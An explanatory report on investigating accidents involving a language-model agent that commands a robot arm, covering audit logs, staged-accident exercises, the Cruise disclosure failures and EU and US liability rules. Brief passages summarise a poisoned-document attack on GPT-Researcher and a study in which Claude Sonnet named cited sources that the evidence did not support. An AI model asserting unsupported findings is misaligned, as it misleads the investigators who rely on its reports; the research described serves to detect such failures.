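The gateway received the outcome 0.66 seconds after sending the command, which gives an average speed of about 0.68 metres per second. For an arm that started from rest, that is consistent with a top speed of 0.88 metres per second. An average of 1.1 would have meant that at least one record was wrong.

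### Testing rival explanations

At least five explanations for this incident are worth testing, and more than one can be true, so investigators shouldn't stop at the first one that fits.

| Explanation | Record that would separate it from the others | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | The model's full input and the exact tool call | The target was the reader's correct position, and nothing in the input mentioned a person |
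| The limit was wrong | The policy file in force, its history and the risk assessment behind it | Version 7 had no rule about people within reach |
| The approver was misinformed | The text and image on the screen | No speed, and an image 39 seconds old by the time of the answer |
| The controller failed | Joint measurements | The arm followed the command and stopped promptly on contact |
| A person was in an unexpected place | Video, a gate switch or a presence sensor | The technician was at the bench from 14:02:20 |

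If the model's input had included "technician working at the reader", the agent's request would have been a mistake even at a permitted speed. If the risk assessment had called for 0.25 metres per second near people but someone had typed 1.0 into the policy, the main problem would have been the policy's limit. If the joint measurements had shown the robot moving at 1.2 metres per second after a command for 0.9, investigators would have examined the controller.

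On the current evidence, the arm did what the operator approved, and the policy allowed it to move quickly towards a person. The operator could have asked for more information, but nothing on the screen suggested a problem. Blaming the technician would also be premature until investigators know whether anyone had told staff to keep clear while the agent was working.

A fatal accident in March 2018 shows why the last explanation needs separate evidence. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them. The worker watched two full cycles and entered one robot's area during the third. A log of that robot's commands could have looked the same in all three cycles.

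Investigators would still want to know why the agent first asked for 1.2 metres per second. The answer may be in a document the agent had read, which can be slow to find. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a similar search in GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research summaries. One summary contained false information. Using the log, an analyst could rule out that the model had made it up or that it came from manipulated web pages. The remaining explanation was a poisoned file in the program's document store. But the log didn't record individual function calls, so it couldn't show which part of the code had brought the file in. After using the log to narrow the search, an analyst still had 1,518 calls to consider, and checking them by hand would have taken hours.

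Cai and colleagues built a tool that traces data through the source code, and it identified the right call in all eight attacks they studied. The tool doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next, and many robot agents work that way. Investigators can avoid much of this search if the robot's log records the name and digest of every file the agent reads.

### Tying each finding to a record

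A laboratory may use a language model to help read a long log, but the model may give correct answers that the evidence doesn't support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with records from simulated banking tasks.

In each of the study's 64 cases, an agent had used a value such as an account number. Two models had to find the earlier records that contained the value and then identify which of those the agent had cited as its source. The agent cited sources by labels such as "in-3", and only a separate table showed which record each label meant. Without that table, the correct answer was often that the evidence was insufficient.

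One of the readers, Claude Sonnet, found every record that contained the value. But in 26 of the 28 cases where it needed the missing table, it named a cited source anyway. It was right in 22 of them, so it would have scored well on a test that checked only for correct answers. Both models gave more properly supported answers when they were given the table.

If the agent in the arm incident wrote that its speed came from "input 3", investigators would need the table that shows what input 3 was. Each line of a timeline should name the record that supports it, as in the table above, and readers should be free to answer "the log doesn't show this". These practices also help human investigators, because they guess too.

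### The ethical black box and staged accidents

Roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017. *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, a blog post about their later project, argues that the law should require all robots, and some AI systems, to carry a device that continuously records their internal state, key decisions and sampled sensor data.

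In the 2022 draft standard, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. One record describes the robot and names a responsible person, another summarises what is stored, and the rest hold operating data. The operating data can include the position the software commanded for each motor, the position the motor reached, and a code for each decision with its reason.

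The draft makes the decision code and all sensor and motor readings optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than timestamps. It has no dedicated field for a refused command or a person's approval, although manufacturers can add fields. Each record has a checksum that can reveal accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so someone could edit a record and recalculate the checksum.

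RoboTIPS, the project that followed, tested the idea by staging accidents and having people investigate them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes plans for three accidents, involving a robot in assisted living, an educational toy and an autonomous vehicle. The project eventually used a wearable robot instead of the vehicle.

| Date | Robot and scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Pepper, a humanoid care robot; five volunteers acted out an accident | Two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it |
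| June 2023 | A toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed, distressing a girl | Investigators found the cause of the misbehaviour |
| February 2024 | A powered exoskeleton worn by a warehouse worker | Investigators explained one accident with high confidence and another with low confidence |

The RoboTIPS website describes the first two. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation and didn't act out the harm to the girl.

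The exoskeleton case is the most informative, because part of the recording failed. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played the wearer ("Paul"), a supervisor ("Mike"), colleagues and a paramedic. Only Paul's actor knew the whole story in advance, so the others first saw the accident as it happened. Two investigators arrived afterwards, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 values recorded one second apart.

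In the story, Paul and Mike scuffled and Mike fell. Paul then went back to work alone, and a box dropped on his face. The investigators soon realised there had been two accidents. In the second, all the recorded values had gone to zero when the box fell, and the investigators correctly concluded that the power had gone out. The organisers had disconnected it on purpose.

The scuffle was harder to investigate. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike. But because of an unplanned fault, the recorder had no data from the sensors that measure the wearer's muscle activity, so the investigators couldn't be confident of this.

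Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also report that a broken recorder could produce a row of zeros. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to tell the two apart. The investigators reached the right answer, but the data alone didn't rule out a recorder fault.

The investigators thought afterwards that they should have read the data before the interviews, so that they could ask better questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive but incomplete. A sensible compromise is to take a short account from each witness at once, before memories fade or people compare notes, then read the log and interview the witnesses again. The investigators also wanted an exoskeleton expert on the team and software that could replay the data.

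These exercises show that people can use a robot's recorder to explain an accident, but not how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without the data. The lead investigator of the exoskeleton case, Carl Macrae, had helped write the project's framework for investigations, so an ordinary company's staff might do less well.

None of these cases involved a robot commanded by a language-model agent. No investigation of such a robot appears to have been widely reported by early December 2026, though companies may have investigated some privately. For now, investigators have to rely on methods used for older robots, software agents and vehicles.

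### When the recordings exist but the facts don't get out

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that good recordings aren't enough. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed what the company did with it, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

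| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The collision. Within minutes Cruise has a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer works out from other data that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath, and tells colleagues |
| 6:28 a.m. | The system announces the full video, after processing all the car's other data |
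| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The video fails to play properly and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its written report, which omits the dragging |

The most important video was therefore ready for more than four hours before anyone knew. A contractor at the scene had also seen a trail of blood and taken photos. More than 100 employees opened the database that held the photos, but its records couldn't show who had looked at which photo.

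By the morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, and staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting had identified it as the biggest issue. They planned to show the full video and answer questions, expecting the video to make clear what had happened without further explanation. But an employee's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, so it didn't make this clear. Meanwhile the company was preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed its car for the first impact. Its press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior members of the team knew this was wrong.

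A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the written report. When an update was due ten days after the collision, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One answered "no", meaning there was no news about her medical condition. The update stated that nothing had changed.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. In November 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors charged that Cruise had meant to impede or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence so far didn't establish an intent to mislead, but Cruise and its owner had hired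 the firm, and it hadn't interviewed any regulators.

A robot laboratory can prevent most of these failures with a few simple steps. Its system should send an alert as soon as important video is ready. One person should keep a dated list of established facts, and whoever writes to a regulator should check each statement against that list on the day it is sent. The laboratory should also log what it shows to outsiders, since Quinn Emanuel couldn't conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown to California's motor vehicle department.

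### Reporting deadlines

Reporting deadlines often fall before the reconstruction is finished. The rules depend on the country and the injury, so a laboratory should check the current ones before an incident happens.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety rules (OSHA) | A death | 8 hours |
| US workplace safety rules (OSHA) | Admission to hospital, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |
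| UK workplace rules (RIDDOR) | An injury that keeps someone from normal work for more than seven days | 15 days from the accident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Generally 15 days after the provider learns of it, or 10 if someone died |
| NHTSA's order, as it stood in 2023 | Certain crashes of automated vehicles | 1 day, with updates after 10 and 30 days |

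The workplace rules apply whether or not an AI system was involved. If the technician in the arm incident had only a bruise, neither the American nor the British rule in the table would require a report. If a hospital admitted the technician for treatment that evening, a US laboratory would have to report the admission within a day. In Britain, deaths and certain serious injuries, such as most broken bones, require notification without delay.

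Article 73 will matter less for robots than it seems to, because of the 2026 amendments described earlier. The Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation will largely determine what robot manufacturers must report about AI.

A first report should separate what the laboratory knows from what it is still checking. For example, "The arm struck a technician at 14:02; we have not yet established when the technician approached" is accurate and can go out within hours. Once the video shows when the technician approached, the laboratory should update the report at once rather than wait for the next deadline.

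### Reviewing the log before anything goes wrong

Regular reviews of the log can reveal a stale camera image or a missing field before it contributes to an accident. They also show whether anyone on the staff can read the log.

A reviewer can start with a random sample of approvals and follow each approved command from the request to the joint measurements. For each one, they should check what the operator saw, how old the image was and how quickly the operator answered. An operator who approves forty prompts in a row, each within a second, probably isn't reading them, perhaps because the system asks too often.

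The size of the sample determines what it can find. If a fraction p of approvals has some problem, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of prompts showed an old image, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a problem that affects 1% of prompts, the reviewer would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The reviewer should separately check every rare but dangerous command, such as a movement near the speed limit.

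Refusals are easiest to interpret as a share of all requests. If an agent had 30 refusals in 2,500 requests one week and 12 in 1,000 the next, the rate was 1.2% both weeks. The reviewer should calculate separate rates for each rule, robot and model version, because a new model can double the refusals on one robot without changing the overall rate much. A sudden fall in the rate also needs an explanation. The agent may have improved, someone may have raised a limit, or commands may be reaching the robot by a route that skips the check. Requesting a forbidden speed with the motors switched off shows whether the check and its log still work.

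Once or twice a year, the laboratory can rehearse a whole investigation, as RoboTIPS did. One person has the arm touch a foam block while nobody is nearby and keeps a private note of what they did. Two colleagues who weren't there then have to preserve the evidence and explain the event from the copies. The laboratory can mark the exercise using the audit questions from Nian and colleagues, listed earlier.

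The organiser can make later rehearsals harder by withholding the video, setting one clock wrong or removing a record from the copy. The team should also draft the first report to a regulator and find out whom to contact at the model provider to preserve data, because both are slow to do for the first time on the day of an accident.

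## Who may see the log, and what does keeping it cost?

Several people and organisations may have a claim to an audit log, but usually none of them holds all of it. An injured person often holds none of it and may need a court order to see any.

| Who | What they usually hold | How they can get more |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that uses the robot | Command records, approvals, video | Data-access law or a contract |
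| Robot manufacturer | Controller data, safety-software versions | A contract, or a court if someone sues it |
| Model provider | The agent's inputs and tool calls, for a limited time | A contract |
| Regulator | Nothing at first | Its legal powers |
| Insurer | Nothing at first | The terms of the policy |
| Injured person | Medical records and their own memory | A court |
| Workers named in the log | Nothing | Data-protection law, for data about themselves |

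In the invented arm incident, each organisation's evidence happens to favour that organisation. The manufacturer's data would show that the arm followed its command and stopped on contact. The model provider's copy would show that nothing in the agent's input mentioned a person. The laboratory's command records would show that operator-07 gave approval. These records are all accurate, but only the saved approval screen shows that the operator was looking at an old image. The laboratory holds that screen and has little reason to volunteer it.

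A laboratory in the EU has some legal help in collecting the other parts. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. *The EU Data Act*, a law-firm guide, includes industrial machinery among these products. If users can't get the data directly, the company that holds it must supply it on a simple electronic request, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The company can withhold data to protect a trade secret only in exceptional circumstances. It must show in writing that serious economic damage is highly likely, according to Hannes Snellman's copy of the text.

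These rights belong to whoever owns or rents the machine, so a technician struck by the arm probably couldn't use them. It's also unclear whether they cover the model provider's copy. A laboratory should therefore settle its rights to that copy in its contract with the provider, along with how quickly the provider will preserve records when asked and whether it will store the laboratory's command IDs with them.

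### What a European court can order

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were careful. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries that a defect causes, but not for lost money alone, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The directive also excludes property that people use only for work, so a laboratory couldn't claim under it for a plate reader that the arm had crushed.

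To get the log, an injured technician must first bring a case and present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Medical records and the operator's note about the accident might be enough. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A court is much more likely to order disclosure of one hour of one arm's log than a month of logs from 100 robots. At 2,000 records per robot per eight-hour day, the hour contains about 250 records and the month contains six million.

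The court can require evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a file of unexplained codes may not satisfy the order. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, which are explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, add that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying its evidence. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the technician.

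Normally the technician has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

The recitals apply the second of these to products that lack legally required logging equipment. A manufacturer that left out the required log could therefore start a case at a disadvantage once the Machinery Regulation's logging rules take effect in January 2027.

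In complex cases, if the technician faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, even with the disclosed evidence, they only have to show that it is likely. The recitals cite having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a detailed log may be its best way to do so.

The disclosure rule has a large gap for robots because it covers only the parties to the case. The directive doesn't make a laboratory liable if it merely uses an arm. In Germany and most of the United States, workplace insurance pays injured employees, who generally can't sue their employer for negligence. So the technician would probably sue the manufacturer, while the most useful records would be at the laboratory. The directive leaves evidence from third parties to national law. An insurer that has paid the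 technician can take over the claim, but it may have the same trouble getting the laboratory's records.

A laboratory can also become a manufacturer under the directive by developing a machine for its own use or by substantially modifying one. Connecting an agent to an existing arm might count as a substantial modification if it both changes the arm's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen and creates or increases a hazard.

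### When the European rules start

The European Union's new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A robot arm sold in 2024 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028. But the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the modification, including when the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. If someone connected an agent to the 2024 arm in 2027, the log's record of that change could determine which rules apply.

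A directive works through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

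National law still governs claims that a laboratory used an agent carelessly. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. They would have let courts order the makers and some users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

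### Lost records in US courts

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three findings that a court must make before it can act:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it expected or was already involved in a lawsuit.
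2. It failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.

Suppose the arm accident happened in the United States and the technician went to hospital. The laboratory could have expected a lawsuit, but it did nothing to stop its ordinary video from expiring a week later. If a copy turned up elsewhere, the court couldn't impose measures under this rule. If no copy existed and the loss harmed the technician's case, the court could order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", a phrase that Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)* quotes. For example, it could let the technician tell the jury that the laboratory had lost the video.

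The court can go further only if it finds that the laboratory meant to deprive the technician of the evidence. It can then presume that the video was unfavourable to the laboratory, tell the jury to presume this, or decide the case against the laboratory. Allman (2020) quotes a description of this "intent to deprive" test as the biggest change in the 2015 amendments.

Before then, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several federal appeals courts had allowed a jury to infer that carelessly destroyed evidence was unfavorable to the party that destroyed it. The amendments ended this for electronic information but didn't change the law on physical objects. In some courts, carelessly throwing away the bent gripper could therefore have worse consequences than carelessly deleting the log.

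| What happened to the record | EU directive | US Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it but won't disclose it | The court presumes a defect | Other rules apply |
| The company lost it through carelessness | No specific rule, but a court may ease the burden of proof | Measures to repair the harm to the other side's case |
| The company deleted it to keep it from the other side | No specific rule; national law may have one | The court may presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case |
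| The company never made it | The court may presume a defect if the law required the logging | The rule doesn't apply |

### Surveillance of operators and bystanders

Managers can use an audit log to watch staff. They could rank operators by how quickly they answer approval prompts and criticise the slowest, which would encourage operators to approve commands without checking them. The liability directive leaves data-protection law in place, so a European laboratory must still limit the personal data it collects to what its purpose requires. Workers can also ask for a copy of the data about themselves.

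To help protect operators' identities, the log can use pseudonyms such as "operator-07", while someone outside the operator's line of management keeps the list of names. Opening the list should require an incident number and a second person's agreement, and should be logged. But a pseudonym gives little protection on a one-person night shift, because anyone with the rota can work out who it was. European law still treats these pseudonymised records as personal data.

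A digest of the person's name protects them less than a random code would. In a laboratory with 50 staff, anyone could calculate the digests of all 50 names and see which one matched.

Routine reviews usually don't need staff names, because reviewers who find a run of hasty approvals should first check the prompts and the workload. The laboratory should agree in writing with its staff not to use the log to rate their performance, and should set out when a manager may identify someone. Otherwise it could collect the data for safety and later use it for something else.

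Video needs to be stored separately from the rest of the log, and fewer people should be able to open it. Pointing the camera at the bench rather than the whole room keeps most bystanders out of the picture. A presence sensor collects even less information about people. In the arm incident, an entry such as "person within reach, 14:02:20" would have supplied the most important missing fact without recording anyone's image, although it wouldn't have shown what the technician was doing.

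### Trade secrets and floor plans

A week of logged robot positions can reveal the layout of a room. The commands may reveal an unpublished laboratory procedure, and a copy of the safety policy would show an intruder which movements it doesn't check.

German industry raised similar concerns about the new disclosure duties. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) object that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence, and call for better protection of trade secrets. The industry federation BDI wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly, according to its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister (2026).

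The German government expects the disclosure rules to cost little. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) estimates that they could cost companies about €26,000 a year in total, and the courts about €35,000. These figures cover the justice system's core work, so they probably leave out what a company spends on documentation before anyone sues, and they don't settle the chambers' objection.

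The directive lets courts protect secrets by restricting who can see a document or attend a hearing. The recitals also mention redacted documents. But redaction creates a problem for a log, since a reader has to trust that nobody changed the remaining parts. The laboratory can solve this by giving each sensitive field its own digest:

d = H(s ‖ x)

Here x is the field's content, such as a position, s is a long random number that the software generates for that field, and H is the hash function, as before. The hash chain covers only d, while s and x go into a restricted store. The laboratory can disclose the speed and withhold the position by giving the reader s and x for the speed field only. The reader then checks that they produce that field's d.

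The random number s prevents guessing. An arm working in a one-metre cube has only 100³, or one million, possible positions to the nearest centimetre. Without s, a computer could calculate all their digests in seconds and find the match. If s is 128 random bits, trying every combination is impractical.

As with PALA-1's headers, the laboratory can later delete private data without breaking the chain, in this case by destroying s and x. The software has to use this method from the start.

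An investigator couldn't check the movement if the laboratory hid all the positions, but the laboratory could give them relative to where the arm started. In the arm incident, the movement from x 0.10, y −0.40 to x 0.39, y −0.06 would become x 0, y 0 to x 0.29, y 0.34. The distance would still be 0.45 metres, but the reader would no longer know where on the bench the arm moved. The new numbers wouldn't match the original digests, so an independent expert would have to compare them with the full records.

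People inside the laboratory need different parts of the log. An engineer tuning a robot arm needs positions but not names, and an insurer needs the records of one incident. The system should also record exactly who opened which records, something Cruise's photo database didn't do.

### Would companies record less?

A log can provide evidence against the company that keeps it, so a cautious lawyer might advise recording as little as possible. Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to prove if its own records contained fifty near misses of the same kind. GDV, the German insurers' association, considers this defence important for keeping product risks insurable.

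Mandatory minimum records and presumptions against companies that withhold evidence reduce this incentive but don't remove it. A company can't disclose an approval record that the software never made, and Rule 37(e) doesn't create a duty to preserve records, let alone to make them. The Machinery Regulation's minimum covers versions of safety software and some safety decisions, so a manufacturer could comply without recording what an operator saw. A useful minimum for agent-controlled robots would also include requests, approvals and outcomes.

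Having no log is risky too. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, for instance because a customer raised a speed limit, but it needs version records to prove this. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company then has to recover the others' shares from them. Under the German bill, these shares depend mainly on which company chiefly caused the harm, and a company without records would struggle to prove that another one did.

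Lawyers who represent injured people also value such records. The American Association for Justice says that data from vehicle event recorders is often the most scientifically reliable evidence for reconstructing a crash. The same data can clear a company that did nothing wrong.

On balance, a manufacturer probably gains from keeping a detailed log. A laboratory that only uses the robot has less incentive to keep one, because the directive's presumptions don't apply to it. Its insurer could strengthen that incentive by making a log a condition of cover.

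### Blame on the person who approved

The log of the arm incident lists operator-07 next to the command that injured the technician, but it doesn't record who decided to leave the speed and a live image off the approval screen. Someone using the log to look for a responsible person will therefore find only operator-07.

The log should show how much time the operator had to answer, as well as what they saw. The record shows that operator-07 answered in 16 seconds, but not whether the operator could have taken a minute. To judge that, a reader needs the prompt's deadline, the number of other prompts waiting and the number the operator had already answered that shift.

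Suppose one person approves every movement of ten robots, each of which makes 330 movements in an eight-hour shift. That person would get 3,300 prompts, or one every 8.7 seconds without a break, and couldn't inspect the bench before each answer. If the log contains these numbers, an investigator can see that the staffing made a real check impossible, whereas an entry with only "approved by operator-07" would make it look as if the operator had a choice.

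The log should therefore also name whoever designed the approval screen, set the deadline and decided how many robots one person would supervise. These decisions change the rules, so they belong in the log for the same reason as a change to a speed limit.

Under the liability directive, if a defect and another person's action together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. If a defective safety layer let the arm strike the technician, its manufacturer couldn't pay the technician less by blaming operator-07 for typing "y". It could still try to recover part of the money from others under national law.

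When the approver is also the person who gets hurt, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if that person was partly at fault. A technician who works alone, approves a movement and is then struck by the arm has the most to lose from a record that doesn't show that the image was old and the speed was missing.

A fuller record may count against the operator if it shows that they had plenty of time and a clear live picture but approved the movement anyway. Operators should at least be able to read the entries about themselves and add their own account before the laboratory sends its report to anyone outside.
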